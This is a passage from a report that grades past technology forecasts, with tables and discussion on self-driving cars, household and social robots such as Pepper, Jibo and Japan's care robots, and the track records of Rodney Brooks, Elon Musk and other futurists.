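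| BCG | 2015 | Partially self-driving cars in large numbers | 2017 | Several carmakers sold supervised motorway systems | Met |
| BCG | 2015 | Urban autopilot | 2022 | Tesla's supervised city driving, November 2022 | Met |
| BCG | 2015 | Fully self-driving cars on the market | 2025 | None on sale to private buyers | Missed |
| BCG | 2015 | $42 billion market for self-driving features | 2025 | No agreed count | Too vague to score |
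| BCG | 2015 | 12.9% of cars built are autonomous to some degree | 2025 | At least twice that with Level 2; near zero without | Missed |
| Business Insider | 2015 | 10 million cars with self-driving features | 2020 | Well over 10 million, nearly all Level 2 | Met |
| Business Insider | 2015 | Cars that need no driver anywhere go on the road | 2019 | None; slip 7 years so far | Missed |
| Insurance executives surveyed by KPMG | 2015 | Little impact from driverless vehicles within five years | 2020 | No visible effect | Met |
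| Insurance executives surveyed by KPMG | 2015 | Little impact in years six to ten | 2025 | No visible effect | Met |
| Albright and colleagues (KPMG) | 2015 | All new vehicles have autonomous capabilities | 2025 | A few models, in limited conditions | Missed |
| Albright and colleagues (KPMG) | 2015 | Personal car insurance could shrink to 40% of its size | 2040 | US losses higher than in 2013 | Too vague to score |
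| Litman | 2015 | Self-driving cars are 2–5% of new sales | 2020s | Far below 1% so far | Not yet due |
| McKinsey | 2016 | Fully autonomous vehicles unlikely to be on the market before this date | 2020 | Waymo's public driverless service, October 2020 | Met |
| McKinsey | 2016 | Up to 15% of new cars fully autonomous | 2030 | Near zero so far | Too vague to score |
| HERE and Swiss Re | 2016 | $594 billion of premiums in 14 markets, before inflation | 2020 | Roughly $550 billion at 2015 prices | Met |
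| IHS | 2016 | Several thousand autonomous vehicles in the US | 2020 | Reached in 2025–26; slip 5–6 years | Met late |
| IHS | 2016 | Nearly 600,000 autonomous cars sold in the year | 2025 | A few thousand | Missed |
| IHS | 2016 | 21 million autonomous cars sold in the year | 2035 | A few thousand in 2025 | Not yet due |
| Arbib and Seba | 2017 | World oil demand peaks at 100 million barrels a day | 2020 | About 104 million in 2025 | Missed |
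| Arbib and Seba | 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles in driverless fleets | 2030 | Under 0.006% in late 2026 | Not yet due |
| Accenture and Stevens Institute of Technology | 2017 | $81 billion of new premiums from autonomous vehicles | 2025 | All US cyber insurance, 2020–25, about $50 billion | Missed |
| Accenture | 2017 | Autonomous vehicles start to bring down car premiums | 2026 | Too few vehicles to have an effect | Missed |
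| Collie and colleagues (BCG) | 2017 | Wide-scale deployment in the biggest US cities | 2025 | None in New York or Chicago; slip 1 year so far | Missed |
| Collie and colleagues (BCG) | 2017 | Nearly 25% of US car passenger miles | 2030 | Under 0.006% in late 2026 | Not yet due |
| Fortune | 2017 | 95% of new vehicles fully autonomous | 2040 | Near zero so far | Not yet due |
| Stevens | 2017 | As many as 23 million autonomous vehicles on US highways | 2035 | A few thousand so far | Too vague to score |

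## Predictions about social and home robots

Business Insider's forecast of ten million self-driving cars came true only because it counted cars with driver assistance. Forecasts of home robots are even harder to judge. Engineers share a scale for automation in cars, but "consumer robot" can mean a robot vacuum, a toy drone, or a machine that talks to lonely people.

Of the 11 claims in this section that are definite enough to score, five (45%) came true on time. These were all three claims about cleaning robots and toys, and two of the eight about robots that keep people company or care for them. One of those two was a prediction that social robots would not sell yet. Assuming 80% confidence in each claim, the Brier score is 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 that 50% confidence would give.

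### One household in ten

The best-known forecast came from Juniper Research, a British firm that sells technology research. *Robots to Reside in more than 1 in 10 American Households* (Juniper Research, 2015) predicted that over a tenth of US households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from under one in 25. *13% of US Households to Own Consumer Robots by 2020* (Crowe, 2015) gave the exact figure. Juniper expected most of the robots to be vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and thought that the technology at the time heavily limited complex robots such as Pepper.

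By about 2019 iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, estimated that more than a tenth of US homes had a robot vacuum cleaner, so the forecast is graded "met". It would have failed if it had meant robots like Pepper, as someone who read only the headline might have assumed. A tenth of US households is about 12.8 million, and SoftBank made 27,000 Peppers worldwide.

*Robot Housekeepers to Reside in More Than 1 in 10 American Households* (Juniper Research, 2017) repeated the forecast for "housekeeping" robots and added that social robots would not gain traction until 2021. Juniper's analyst Steffen Sorrell called social robots "little more than expensive smart home speakers", and many cost more than five times as much as Amazon's Echo. Juniper was right that social robots would not catch on before 2021, but they did not catch on that year either, so the table grades the two parts of the claim separately.

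Juniper also forecast that worldwide shipments of housekeeping robots would rise from 15.7 million in 2017 to 48 million in 2020. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted about 18.5 million household robots sold in 2020 but only about 6.1 million in 2017, so the two organisations were already counting different things when Juniper made the forecast. Nobody has published a 2020 count on Juniper's definition, so the claim is too vague to score. The forecast growth rate seems to have been about right, since both series roughly triple over the three years.

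ABI Research (2015) used an even wider category and forecast that sales of consumer robots would grow from 33 million in 2015 to 165 million, worth $17 billion, in 2025. The IFR's figures for 2015 add up to only about 5.4 million, because ABI included small drones and many more toys. Robotic toys made up over half of ABI's 2015 total, and ABI expected drones to make up over half by 2021. About 20 million robot vacuum cleaners were sold worldwide in 2024, so whether 2025 sales came close to 165 million depends almost entirely on which toys and drones are counted.

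### 31 million cleaners and 37,500 helpers

The IFR's forecasts are the most useful of the group because they cover each kind of robot separately. In *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019* (IFR, 2016), it expected sales of 31 million household robots between 2016 and 2019, about 30 million of them for cleaning floors. It also expected sales of 11 million entertainment robots, mostly toys, and 37,500 robots to assist elderly and disabled people. Assistance robots made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 42 million robots it forecast for "personal and domestic use".

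The first two forecasts came true. The IFR's later yearly counts add up to roughly 40 million household robots and 13 million entertainment robots, and the forecasts said only that sales would reach the stated numbers. There is no comparable four-year total for the third forecast, which would have required average sales of about 9,400 a year, twice the 4,700 sold in 2015.

Robot cleaners sold well, but the companies and countries that expected to profit from them did not always do so. Brooks (2026), who co-founded iRobot, writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company has placed 55 million of them in homes. iRobot nonetheless filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, after years of losing sales to cheaper Chinese rivals. Japan had led earlier robot booms, but JSPMI, a Japanese institute that studies the machinery industry, notes that the service robots that found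 a market quickly, such as vacuum cleaners, came mainly from foreign makers.

### Japan's care robots

Japan's government wanted robots that could look after people because it expected a shortage of hundreds of thousands of care workers by 2025. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2015), in *Summary of Japan's Robot Strategy*, set three goals for 2020: a care-robot market worth 50 billion yen a year, zero risk of back injury to care workers from lifting people, and 80% of people willing to use robots in care, up from 59.8% for giving care and 65.1% for receiving it. These were targets rather than forecasts, but the tables include them because they also grade carmakers' launch goals.

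The government's third goal was only for 80% of people to accept the idea of care by robots, but the Irish Times reported it under the title *Japan: robots will care for 80% of older people by 2020*. No comparable later survey shows whether the goal was met.

The market fell far short of the goal of 50 billion yen in one year. METI's *「ロボット介護機器開発・導入促進事業」研究開発プロジェクト（終了時評価）の概要* (2020), the economy ministry's review of its own programme, reports that medical and care institutions had installed a little over 9,400 of the robots the programme helped to develop by March 2019. Even at a million yen each, those robots would total about 9.4 billion yen over several years. Other makers' robots would add to the total but could hardly close the gap.

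The ministry had aimed for ten installations and achieved about 940 times that number. It had also aimed for 50 models, but companies had launched only 32 by October 2019, including 11 variants of other models and two on test sale. The programme cost 11.1 billion yen. Its outside reviewers thought that it had laid useful groundwork, particularly on safety standards, but had made no great impact on society because care workers and engineers did not understand the real problems of care well enough.

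Eight projects tried to build a robot that would help people move around indoors, and none reached the market. The engineering was hard. The robot had to be small and light enough to move through a home, but small, light robots tip over when someone leans on them. It also had to help people stand up, which requires following the way their weight shifts as well as lifting them.

The next programme, from 2018 to 2020, aimed to bring seven robots to market and brought two, according to METI's *「ロボット介護機器開発・標準化事業」終了時評価 評価用資料* (2021). The ministry argued that such products take five or six years to develop. Of the six projects on robots that talk to older people, one had a product on sale, two had stopped and three were still in development, including one that used Pepper.

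Nursing homes mostly bought sensors. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) analysed a national survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes and found that 26% used some kind of robot in 2017, up from 17.6% a year earlier. In 14.9% of homes, robots monitored residents, for example by detecting that someone had left their bed. Only 2.8% had robots to talk to residents, and 7.7% had robots to help lift them, far too few to reach the goal of no back injuries.

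Eggleston and colleagues also studied how the robots affected staffing in nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may be better run, so comparing them with other homes would be misleading. The researchers instead relied on large differences in how many robots Japan's prefectures planned to subsidise, which seem unrelated to local staffing. Robots made it easier to keep staff, and homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts.

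The ethnographer James Wright reached a gloomier conclusion in the 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. Asian Robotics Review quotes Wright's remark that "the care robots themselves required care", since staff had to move, clean, boot up and keep explaining them. It also reports that barely 10% of Japan's care facilities use such robots. Both accounts may be right, because a bed sensor needs little attention once installed, while a talking robot needs a member of staff beside it. In *AI is coming for our aging parents, ready or not* (Gulf Today, 2026), a columnist describes a Pepper robot leading an exercise class in a Japanese care home while a human handler did the same movements next to it.

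The EU-Japan Centre's *Human Assistant Robotics in Japan* (2016) gave a forecast that the Japanese care-robot market would grow from 16.7 billion yen in 2015 to 404.3 billion in 2035. Steady growth at that rate, about 17% a year, would have put the market at about 37 billion yen in 2020, so even this forecast was less ambitious than the government's target. Japan has since set a goal that PwC (2026) describes as 90% of care providers using "ICT, care robots and so on" by 2029. A provider could presumably meet that goal with record-keeping software alone.

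### Pepper, Jibo, Kuri, Anki and Moxie

Launch dates for social robots slipped less than those for driverless cars. In June 2014 SoftBank said its robot Pepper would go on sale in February 2015. Developers could buy it then, but the public had to wait until June. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot designed by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, was due to reach its crowdfunding backers at the end of 2015. According to The Robot Report, the first units shipped in September 2017, after delays so long that the crowdfunding site Indiegogo had offered refunds.

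What happened after launch was worse.

| Robot | Price | On sale | End | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper (SoftBank) | 198,000 yen, plus monthly fees | 2015 | Production stopped in August 2020 | 27,000 made |
| Jibo | $899 | 2017 | Company closed in 2018; server shutdown announced in March 2019 | Not published |
| Kuri (Mayfield Robotics, part of Bosch) | $699 | Pre-orders from January 2017 | Cancelled in July 2018 | Most buyers never received one |
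| Cozmo and Vector (Anki) | About $180 and $250 | 2016 and 2018 | Company closed in May 2019 | Hundreds of thousands of Cozmos |
| Moxie (Embodied) | $1,499, later $799 | 2020 | Closure announced in December 2024 | Not published |

SoftBank sold Pepper as a companion for the home and an assistant for shops. Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021), in *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions*, report that it could make eye contact and a little small talk. Its selling point was an "emotion engine", but engineers found that Pepper switched between moods too quickly to seem natural. SoftBank stopped production after unsold robots piled up, and Taipei Times' *Softbank ceases Pepper production, cutting jobs* reports that restarting production would be expensive. SoftBank made 27,000 Peppers in six years. By the IFR's 2020 count, people worldwide bought that many household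 robots about every 13 hours.

Visitors to Pepper's early demonstrations often asked whether it could vacuum. In 2018 SoftBank brought out Whiz, a robot that cleans floors for businesses.

Anki's failure is the hardest to explain, because its robots were cheap and people bought them. The company had sold more than 1.5 million robots, including toy racing cars, and took in nearly $100 million in 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Consumer Robotics Company Anki Abruptly Shuts Down*. It closed when a late-stage deal with an investor fell through. Sony did better with an expensive robot dog, the new Aibo. It had sold more than 11,000 by 2018, but Sony could afford to run a business too small for a start-up's investors.

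### Why owners lost interest

Jibo's high price was the obvious explanation for its failure. When Jibo arrived, the Echo had been on sale for almost three years and cost nearly $700 less, according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*. Pepper was also more expensive than it looked, because a three-year service plan and insurance brought the total to more than a million yen. But high prices can't explain why Anki failed too.

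In *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, an IEEE Spectrum article, a robotics researcher suggests that the main problem was keeping people interested. These robots handled conversation one turn at a time, so an owner could ask a question and get an answer but could not interrupt or refer back to yesterday's conversation. Their gestures also soon became repetitive. This fits the results of a University of Twente trial, in which researchers put 70 rabbit-shaped robots in Dutch homes for about six months and many households stopped using them before the end.

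The same researcher, whose doctoral supervisor founded Jibo, rejects the idea that a social robot is just a smart speaker with a motor. Some owners were upset when Jibo stopped working, and in laboratory studies people also react more strongly to a physical robot than to a voice. The researcher may well be right, but attachment among the few people who bought a robot is little evidence of how many others would want one.

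These robots also depended on servers that their makers had to keep running. Jibo's owners paid once, but the company's costs continued for as long as the robot was in use. In March 2019 Jibo played its owners a message saying that its servers would soon shut down, which would limit its functions, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye*. Anki's customers faced the same worry two months later. When Embodied ran out of money in 2024, it warned parents that Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, would stop working and offered advice on how to break the news. It later released software that let technically minded owners run the robot from their own computers.

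### Where companion robots helped

Robots have had more success in a few narrow uses with older people. The best studied of these robots is PARO, a furry robot seal from Japan that moves and makes noises when stroked. It does not talk, and costs about $6,000. Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a trial with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, assigning each home at random to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes with a PARO three times a week for ten weeks, those in the second had a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and those in the third received their usual care.

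Residents with the working robot showed more pleasure than those who had usual care, and they were less agitated in video recordings, though not on the standard questionnaire. They also talked to the seal and looked at it more than residents with the switched-off version did. But the working seal did no better than the switched-off one on mood and agitation. Most of the benefit seems to have come from holding a soft toy, which costs much less than the $6,000 robot.

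ElliQ, the other frequently cited example, is a tabletop robot that starts conversations, suggests exercise and reminds people to take their medicine. Since 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging has given it to more than 800 older people, many of them living alone. The office reported that users interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, and that loneliness fell by 95%. The usage figures are impressive because most social robots lost people's interest within weeks. The loneliness figure deserves much less weight because it comes from users' own answers, there was no comparison group, and people who expected to dislike the robot had presumably not asked for one.

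Both robots reached people through care homes or public agencies instead of shops. ElliQ's maker also charges a subscription, which can pay for the servers. Placing a few thousand robots in care programmes is an achievement, but it is far from the household market that SoftBank and Jibo's investors hoped for.

### Late, or wrong?

The researcher in IEEE Spectrum compared Jibo, Kuri and Cozmo to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that failed in the 1990s shortly before similar devices succeeded. The comparison implies that the makers of social robots had the right idea too early. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, seem to support that view because they let a robot hold a long conversation and remember the last one, which removes the limitation people complained about most.

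Embodied gave its Moxie robot a language model in 2023, so it could talk far better than Jibo had, but the company still failed the following year. Better conversation may have increased running costs, since a company has to pay for computing each time someone talks to the robot. More than seven years after Anki closed, no company has sold social robots to households on a scale close to that of Anki's Cozmo.

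Humanoid robots are the other reason to think that the forecasts were only early. Research firms' estimates of worldwide shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000 robots, most of them made by Chinese companies such as AgiBot and Unitree. Few went to homes. The main buyers were laboratories, schools, factories, and businesses that rent out robots for events. Even if every one had gone to a household, the total would have been less than 0.1% of that year's robot vacuum shipments.

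The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. A remote worker can steer it through chores it can't do alone, using its cameras to see. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reported in October that no robot could yet reliably do a whole load of laundry, and that even folding was difficult. Brooks knows of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can find its way around an ordinary cluttered home.

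AI companions arrived as software rather than as robots. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, opened to the public in 2022 and had about 20 million monthly users within two years. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. An app needs no factory, runs on a phone the user already owns, and can be given up with little loss.

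Ian Pearson, a British futurist, got this order right. In a 2015 report for Bondara, an online sex shop that wanted publicity, he predicted that virtual sex would be commonplace by 2030, well before robots became common partners. He also expected some form of robot sex to appear in very wealthy households by 2025 and to overtake sex between humans by 2050. The 2025 prediction was loose enough to come true in a modest way. From 2018 an American doll maker sold a head that talks and moves its face for several thousand dollars, but the attached body does not move. Nothing on sale in 2026 suggests that the 2050 prediction will come true.

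Whether the old forecasts were late or wrong therefore depends on whether they were about capabilities or sales. Sorrell said better hearing, vision and emotional understanding would make people want social robots. AI systems gained much of this two or three years after Juniper's date, so the capability forecast was late. Sales of social robots did not follow, and a phone app does not count as a home robot, so the table still lists Juniper's claim about 2021 as a miss.

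| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2014 | Pepper on sale to the public | February 2015 | June 2015; slip 4 months | Met late |
| Jibo | 2014 | Robots delivered to backers | 2015 | September 2017; slip nearly 2 years | Met late |
| Japan's Cabinet Secretariat | 2015 | Care-robot market of 50 billion yen | 2020 | About 9,400 robots from the state programme installed by March 2019 | Missed |
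| Japan's Cabinet Secretariat | 2015 | No risk of back injury when care workers lift people | 2020 | 7.7% of nursing homes had lifting robots in 2017 | Missed |
| Japan's Cabinet Secretariat | 2015 | 80% of people willing to use care robots | 2020 | No comparable later survey | Too vague to score |
| Juniper Research | 2015 | Over 1 in 10 US households own a consumer robot | 2020 | Robot vacuums alone passed a tenth by about 2019 | Met |
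| ABI Research | 2015 | 165 million consumer robots sold in the year | 2025 | No agreed count of toys and drones | Too vague to score |
| Pearson | 2015 | Some form of robot sex in very wealthy households | 2025 | Dolls with talking, moving heads on sale from 2018 | Met |
| Pearson | 2015 | Robot sex overtakes sex between humans | 2050 | Very rare so far | Not yet due |
| IFR | 2016 | 31 million household robots sold, 2016–19 | 2019 | Roughly 40 million | Met |
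| IFR | 2016 | 11 million entertainment robots sold, 2016–19 | 2019 | Roughly 13 million | Met |
| IFR | 2016 | 37,500 robots for elderly and disabled people sold, 2016–19 | 2019 | No comparable total | Too vague to score |
| EU-Japan Centre | 2016 | Japanese care-robot market of 404.3 billion yen | 2035 | Far below so far | Not yet due |
| Juniper Research | 2017 | 48 million housekeeping robots shipped in the year | 2020 | 18.5 million on the IFR's narrower count | Too vague to score |
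| Juniper Research | 2017 | Social robots gain no traction before this date | 2021 | Jibo, Kuri and Anki closed; Pepper production stopped | Met |
| Juniper Research | 2017 | Social robots start to gain traction | 2021 | No mass market by late 2026; slip 5 years so far | Missed |
| METI | 2017 | Seven new care robots on the market | 2020 | Two | Missed |

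## Futurists and technologists with a public record

Ian Pearson's three forecasts about robots and virtual sex are too few to tell skill from luck. Scorers have checked whole sets of predictions by some other individuals and found hit rates from 3% for a well-known physicist to 100% for an economist. Much of the gap comes from what each person chose to predict and how strictly the scorer interpreted the predictions.

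### Rodney Brooks's list

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published predictions, with dates attached, about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) explained that he was reacting to hype that had made people fear, for example, that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear. He promised to grade the list every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

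Each prediction is dated "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. A few have both an earliest and a latest date. Brooks has never changed the 2018 wording, and as each date comes up he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Unlike a prediction that something will happen by a given year, a "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event has not happened when the stated year begins, and wrong as soon as it happens before then.

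In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. He found this ironic, since many readers in 2018 had thought he was very pessimistic.

### A second grading

Brooks grades his own predictions, so his grades need checking. The table at the end of this section covers every claim on his list about driverless cars, robots and AI that fell due by the end of 2026, plus one with a later date whose outcome is already clear. Where he gave both an earliest and a latest date, the table counts them as two claims. It leaves out a claim dated "by 2017" because that date had passed when he published the list.

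Four of the 17 claims are too vague to score, and 12 of the other 13 (92%) came true. If each claim is given 80% confidence, the Brier score is 0.09. No other list from these years has a hit rate close to 92%, with Gartner's at 22% and the carmakers' at 12%.

Brooks's one miss is a prediction he still treats as open. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. He refused to count it because the cars get help from remote staff and are more selective than human drivers about where they stop. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo rarely dropped him right at his house.

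Brooks weakened the first objection in his mid-2026 review, when he agreed to count services with remote help towards another prediction, about taxis in 50 cities. The second objection sets a stricter test than the 2018 wording. An earlier item on the same list describes taxis with dedicated stops, marked like bus stops, and "arbitrary" distinguishes this prediction from that one. A Waymo passenger gives an address and the car finds somewhere nearby to stop, as human drivers often do on a crowded street. The grade is therefore "missed". On Brooks's reading it would be "not yet due", and the hit rate would be 12 out of 12.

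Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He thinks large language models fulfilled this in 2023. He had also said that papers on it already existed when he made the prediction, and the key paper on language models had appeared in June 2017.

But language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks describes them in the same scorecard as networks of the familiar kind with many more layers. He admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. Taken literally, his prediction is still open. The "no earlier than 2023" half is met because nothing has gone beyond deep learning, and the "by 2027" half is not yet due. If language models did count, the first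 half would be a close call, since ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022.

Brooks seems too hard on himself about conversational agents. In 2018 he predicted that by 2025 people would be using agents that carry long-term context and don't easily fall into repeated patterns. He accepted in 2024 that ChatGPT had met the second condition, but in 2026 he marked the prediction too optimistic because language models still lacked lasting memory. However, OpenAI began adding memory of earlier conversations to ChatGPT in 2024 and extended it to all past chats in 2025. Brooks wants something closer to a person's memory of events, but his prediction required only long-term context, so it was met.

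Several other claims held up narrowly or only because of their wording. Brooks said that no major US city would have even a restricted driverless taxi service before 2021. He discusses San Francisco in 2023, but Waymo's service in the suburbs of Phoenix, which opened in October 2020, is a harder case. The claim is correct if those suburbs don't count as major cities. But two of them, Mesa and Chandler, are among the 100 biggest US cities, the yardstick Brooks uses elsewhere on the list, so the claim is too vague to score.

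Rodney Brooks predicted that driverless package-delivery vehicles would not operate in part of a major city before 2023. In April 2021 the start-up Nuro began delivering Domino's pizzas in one area of Houston in vehicles with no room for a driver. Whether his prediction was right depends on whether pizza delivery counts as package delivery.

Brooks also predicted that before 2025 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a vehicle and putting it inside the front door. In 2019, Ford and the robot maker Agility released a video of a two-legged robot climbing out of a van and leaving a parcel on the front step. Brooks calls the video theatre, and it doesn't contradict his prediction in any case, because the robot leaves the parcel outside.

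### Why "no earlier than" is hard to get wrong

Conditions such as "inside the front door" make an ordinary prediction riskier but a "no earlier than" claim safer, because the claim holds if any one condition is unmet by the date. Brooks said that before 2023 there would be no profitable garage where cars park themselves in a space free of people. Germany approved a self-parking system at a Stuttgart airport garage in November 2022, a month before his date, but people use that garage too, and nobody has shown that it makes money.

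Slow progress can't make a "not before" prediction wrong. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he is right, but he now thinks that even 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic". His prediction would get the same grade whether electric cars reached 30% in 2027 or 2060. Brooks noticed this problem in an earlier scorecard and considered a separate colour for predictions he had marked accurate about events that still hadn't happened years later.

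The two kinds of claim can be compared directly. Of the 11 scorable "no earlier than" claims in the table, ten are met. Only two scorable claims there say that something will happen by a date, and both are met. The spaceflight part of the list adds four more:

- A private company would launch test pilots on a sub-orbital flight by 2018. Virgin Galactic did so that December.
- People would reach orbit on a US rocket by 2021. SpaceX carried them in 2020.
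- A second US company would do the same by 2022. Boeing managed it in 2024.
- Tourists would be making sub-orbital flights more than once a week by 2026. Blue Origin suspended its flights in January 2026.

Four of the six were on time, or three by Brooks's own harsher grade for conversational agents. He is also good at forecasting events, but his accuracy there is far below 92%.

Brooks's "no earlier than" claims were still useful in 2018, because prominent people were predicting earlier dates. He reprints 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen have now come due, and by his strict definition none has come true. Readers who believed him instead of the carmakers would have made better plans, but they would have done about as well by assuming that nothing on the executives' list would arrive on time.

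Claims of this kind fail when a technology suddenly speeds up, as robotaxis did. In January 2023, Brooks expected progress to be even slower overall than he had thought in 2018, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone 18 months later. In mid-2026 he believed that Waymo would reach the ten cities it had promised for the year, and it was in 14 by September. His claim that such services won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028 still looks safe, but Waymo would now need to grow less than fourfold in 2027 to reach 50, not the fivefold he calculated.

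He was further off about AI in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Investment and model abilities grew rapidly over the next three years. Because he hedged the warning with "may", it could not count as a miss.

His record is also good partly because of the forecasts he didn't make. For example, he didn't predict how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times in the eight years before 2018. It has now flown more than 580 times, a growth rate of 38% a year that he calls very surprising. A cautious "no earlier than" forecast about its launches would probably have been wrong.

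In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that forecasters go wrong by confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment. He thinks a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. That fits robots and cars well, but language models went from the 2017 transformer paper to a hit product in five and a half years. Brooks could reply that the neural networks underneath date from around 1960, but a forecaster in 2018 had no way to know which old idea would soon succeed. His scepticism has been most accurate about machines that have to move around in the physical world.

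### Elon Musk's 43 predictions

Musk, by contrast, nearly always predicts that something will happen soon. For their audit, published in April 2025, Greenberg and M. searched his posts on X for words such as "predict" and "will". They also searched Google for interviews and news stories, and asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to find predictions without favouring hits or misses. They checked every result by hand and published their spreadsheet.

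Seven of 43 predictions by Elon Musk (16%) came true on time. They were 2 of the 17 about Tesla and cars, 2 of the 10 about SpaceX, 2 of the 6 about society and 1 of the 2 about his brain-implant company, Neuralink. None of the other eight came true, including the only one about AI.

The carmakers in the section on launch dates also scored two out of 17. Three of their claims were Musk's, so the two sets overlap. On cars, he was about as unreliable as the rest of the industry, though his claims got more attention.

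If each of the 43 predictions had the even chance that Musk says he aims for, and they were independent, the odds of seven or fewer hits would be about 1 in 220,000. They may not be independent, because one wrong belief, for instance about how soon cars will drive themselves, can make several predictions fail. That would make a bad run likelier than the calculation suggests, but the record still doesn't support the claim of even odds.

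Greenberg and M. have several doubts about their result. They had to judge what counted as a prediction and whether it came true. They probably didn't find every prediction, and they suspect that the press bias mentioned in the opening section is stronger for recent years. That bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion. For the true rate to be 50%, the search must have missed 29 correct predictions, even if it missed no wrong ones.

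### Professional futurists

In September 2022, Dan Luu reviewed an older group, taking the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people already known to be good or bad at predicting. Only three had made enough precise predictions to calculate a meaningful accuracy rate. Patrick Dixon, a British business speaker, scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% (4 out of 59) and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, based on about half of one book. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score or made predictions for dates still far away.

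Most of these futurists and technologists made their predictions by extending a trend. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and expected homes to have many of them by 2005. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the true rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, so Kurzweil had exaggerated the trend he was extending.

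Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had published a more favorable assessment that June, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics had replied that such forecasts always fail. To find out whether thoughtful people can foresee technology decades ahead, he paid the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were famous for their stories, so their fame didn't depend on having been right.

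Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction the three had published, and pulled out the predictions about technology. It graded each prediction as right or wrong, or put it in a third group for ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left out the third group. The final column below counts those predictions as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, as Karnofsky counts | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
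|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), the Arb report, called the three writers neither great nor terrible.

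Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss, but the last column shows that this explains only four to nine percentage points of the gap between Arb's figures and Luu's 3 to 10%. Luu's more important objection is that Arb marked as "unambiguously right" some passages that Luu would not have scored at all, including one in which the writer only asks whether computers might make sport less interesting. Most of the predictions also had no date, and Arb gave these the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

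The rules used for the tables would exclude most of Arb's set because the predictions lack dates. Among the difficult, dated predictions about technology that Karnofsky lists, 11 of 18 were right, five of them by Asimov. That is a good result from a tiny sample. Karnofsky has a fair case that some writers foresaw the future in broad terms, but people who must make a decision by a certain year need Luu's stricter standard.

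A later experiment shows that scores depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract the predictions from one Asimov article and score them using Arb's three grades. The model's list included ten of Arb's predictions, and seven of those received the same score from both. The model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's, even after Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer.

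The two sides also disagree about how to treat confidence. Karnofsky cites a study that judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95% sure of their forecasts, which makes them badly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that they were overconfident but credits them with a separate ability to make interesting predictions that come true nearly half the time. That distinction is reasonable for a historian, but readers in 1967 had only the forecasts as Kahn and Wiener confidently presented them.

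### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes predictions for 2009 and 2019, so scorers could test his forecasts at ten and twenty years. The researcher Stuart Armstrong split the 2019 chapter into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers graded them on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false).

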